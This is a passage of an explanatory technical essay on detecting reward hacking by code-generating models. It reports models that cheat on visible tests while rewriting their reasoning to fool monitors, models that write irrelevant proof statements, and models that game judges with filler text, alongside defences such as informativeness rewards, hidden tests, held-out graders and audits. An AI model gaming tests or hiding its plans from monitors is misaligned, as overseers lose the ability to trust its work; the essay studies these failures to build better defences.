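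Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (how easily a person could follow it) and *coverage* (how completely it accounted for the answer). Reasoning from the model trained on the Python task reward alone scored 4.0 on legibility but only 0.8 on coverage. Adding a reward for legibility could not have raised the legibility score, even though the reasoning left out most of what a grader needed.

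### A low score with two meanings

Zhou and Tao compared three monitors by training Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against them on Python problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. Two monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final program, because a program written only for the visible test needs little thought. The third was a probe that read the model's internal activations. Before training, on a balanced set of recorded examples, each monitor ranked a cheating example above an honest one 73% to 78% of the time (chance is 50%).

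The researchers ran the training three times with each monitor. In all six runs with the first two monitors, the median score ended at zero, which would normally suggest that the cheating had stopped. But only the hidden tests distinguished the worst runs from the better ones. The share of programs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94% across the six runs. In the worst runs, the generator had changed its reasoning in ways that lowered the score without changing what it delivered.

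The probe failed because the researchers had validated it at one position in the text, but the training code applied it at another, where its score was almost zero from the first step. At least 95% of the programs cheated in each of the three training runs that used the probe. A monitor can pass its evaluation and still miss cheating during training, and its low scores can be mistaken for a sign that the generator is not cheating.

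The cheating rate stayed at or below 16% in three of the six runs with the first two monitors, compared with 98% in the single run without a monitor. These are too few runs to tell whether the monitors helped. Zhou and Tao also used a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model (a small $\beta$ in the formula above). They note that earlier researchers got honest behaviour in the same environment when both this penalty and the penalty for detected cheating were strong enough.

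### Keeping reasoning informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent concealment by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. For a task $x$, the generator writes 16 pairs of reasoning $z_k$ and output $o_k$. The measure for pair $i$ is

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x).$$

The measure is high when a program is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from other attempts. If a program has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.1 across the reasoning from all 16 attempts, the measure is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The measure is zero if every piece of reasoning makes the program equally probable. The researchers divided the measure by the output's length and capped the resulting reward.

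With this reward added to the task and monitor rewards, the generator gradually stopped cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating on the mathematics problems. It still cheated on the Lean task, but much less. The method needs no labels showing which programs are honest, so developers could use it where they have no ground truth.

The measure may also be open to exploitation. Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model on science questions and, in two versions of its instructions, told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of responses whose reasoning contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26% with one version and 55% with the other. But they found no meaningful increase in the measure, and a judge labelled only about 1% of responses as deliberate attempts to exploit it.

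The idea could extend to explanations delivered with code, although it was tested only on reasoning. In the interval task, the sentence "touching intervals are merged" would earn nothing if the generator wrote it above every program, because it wouldn't make any particular program more likely. An explanation that the comparison is strict would earn more, and it would also point a grader to the fault. But the measure doesn't depend on whether the program is correct, so an informative explanation would earn as much for a wrong program as for a correct one.

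### Why code differs from reasoning

Developers can leave a model's reasoning out of the reward, because the user asked only for a program. OpenAI treats letting graders see the reasoning during training as an error, and has built a system to detect such cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines what happened when this safeguard was missing. OpenAI shared its findings with Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, before publication.

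An affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the rewards, and its measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the reasoning remained informative. Its main doubt is about rare events. The comparison couldn't have detected a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases, and in a very large training run, even weak pressure might teach a model to stop mentioning something it had revealed only occasionally.

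Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function and affected three Claude models. As a further safeguard, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring during training how reliably monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

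Delivered code can't have the same protection, because the grader has to judge it. Models also seem to shape their code more easily than their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study in which models were given instructions such as avoiding a certain word. Most followed these instructions less than 10% of the time in their reasoning, but the same models followed them between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time in their final output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this limited control over reasoning as reassuring. However, the study tested whether models can change their reasoning on request, and the experiments by Anwar and colleagues show that training can change it anyway.

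A program's faults are in its code, so someone with more time, better tests or a proof checker can still find them later. Reasoning lacks this advantage because it can omit a plan and leave no trace of it. A written explanation can also leave things out, and when graders reward it, it has the further weakness that training shapes it directly.

Kim and Lee reduce the pressure on the solver's reasoning by training a separate translator to write the text that the verifier reads. The solver isn't fully isolated, because it is still rewarded for correct answers, and Redwood Research notes that training on outputs alone can also change a model's reasoning.

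### What each method leaves open

The methods differ in how much of the check the generator controls. The table lists the main way a generator could exploit each method and the closest evidence from optimisation.

| Method | What training can exploit | Closest test under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training | Any consistent mistake by the current verifier | Attacks of up to 8,000 steps on school mathematics |
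| Readable style | A scorer's preferences, which wrong code can also satisfy | The discriminator used by Damani and colleagues, without human judgements |
| Written explanation | Omissions, and claims the grader doesn't check | Monitors that read reasoning |
| Tests | Untested inputs, or expected outputs the generator chose | Training on easy or weak tests, by Wen and colleagues and by Zhang |
| Machine-checked proof | A weak or empty specification | Tan's Dafny training, and the Lean task used by Anwar and colleagues |
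| Smaller units | Mismatches between units that look correct separately | None |

Style offers the least protection, because a generator can improve it without changing what the program does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The scores rose when the optimiser made the model begin every rationale with a standard passage that was full of terms the judge favoured but added no meaning.

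Tests require the generator to produce the right output only for the inputs they check. The rest of its behaviour can drift further from the request the longer it optimises. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this by comparing public scores, which were available while code was being revised, with private ones, and found that the gap widened as revision continued. This can happen without any change to the model's weights, so a generator that passed every check in training can still exploit a grader afterwards if it can keep revising its code until the grader approves. Having the model critically review its work helped on one benchmark under narrow conditions but didn't consistently help on the other.

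A proof gives the generator the least room to exploit the grader if someone else writes the specification. In the Lean task used by Anwar and colleagues, the generator wrote the formal statements itself, and it learned to write ones that were valid but unrelated to the original theorem.

For divided code, the risk is inferred from how the reward would work. If the generator were rewarded for each unit separately, a mismatch like the one between `share_point` and `merge` would not lower its reward, so the reward has to depend on the assembled program as well.

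### Refreshing the grader

Retraining the grader on the generator's latest mistakes makes the grader harder to exploit, at least in mathematics, but it always lags behind the generator. Each round of prover-verifier training trains the generator last, so the final grader has never trained on the final generator's mistakes. Developers could retrain the grader once more and use it only to check finished code, not to train the generator.

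The new mistakes also have to be realistic. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test writer on buggy programs and replaces them with harder ones as the test writer improves, because a fixed set would limit what it can learn. It warns that bugs written on request may teach the test writer to recognise artificial flaws. The sneaky role has the same weakness, since its errors are deliberate, unlike a generator's ordinary errors. A refreshed grader should therefore train on both kinds of error, though neither can teach it about bugs that the ground truth misses.

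### Graders that stay out of training

Developers can keep one grader out of the reward and compare its verdicts with those of the grader used in training. If the training grader's approval rate rises and the held-out grader's doesn't, the generator is probably exploiting the training grader. This check works only if the two graders make different mistakes. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues played no part in the generator's training, but the generator trained on the two-test reward still misled them, because their own tests had similar gaps. A second model from the same family may share even more of the first one's mistakes.

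A held-out grader also loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of the generator. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 10%, and the grader checks 100 programs from each. By chance alone, the best-scoring version will appear to have an error rate of about 5%. Developers should therefore use one set of checks to choose the version and another to report its error rate.

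Hidden tests are the best-supported defence for code, since they were the only measurement in Zhou and Tao's experiment that showed which runs involved cheating. They must be kept out of the reward, because once their results affect it, training can also exploit whatever the tests miss. The experiment used only two hidden tests per problem, and Zhou and Tao point out that a program could pass them all without implementing the intended solution.

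The process that runs the tests needs protection too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats the agent's code as potentially hostile, so it rebuilds each program from source and runs it under an account with restricted permissions. It also tests each new requirement on cases that the previous version fails, so leaving the code unchanged earns no credit.

### Human audits

People can check things the tests don't cover, including whether the program does what the user wanted. An audit should randomly sample programs that the grader accepted after training, because a sample of ordinary code would miss the mistakes that training selected for. If 300 sampled programs contain no faults, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted programs are wrong.

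That calculation assumes that the auditors find every fault. If they miss half, the same clean result only supports a limit of about 2%. The limit should be higher still if training has made the remaining faults harder for people to see, as it did for the students who had ten minutes per program. Developers can measure how often auditors miss faults by mixing in programs with known faults, preferably ones that the trained generator wrote and hidden tests caught. At an hour per program, auditing one version of the generator would take 300 hours, so audits are more practical for checking a final grader than for supplying rewards.
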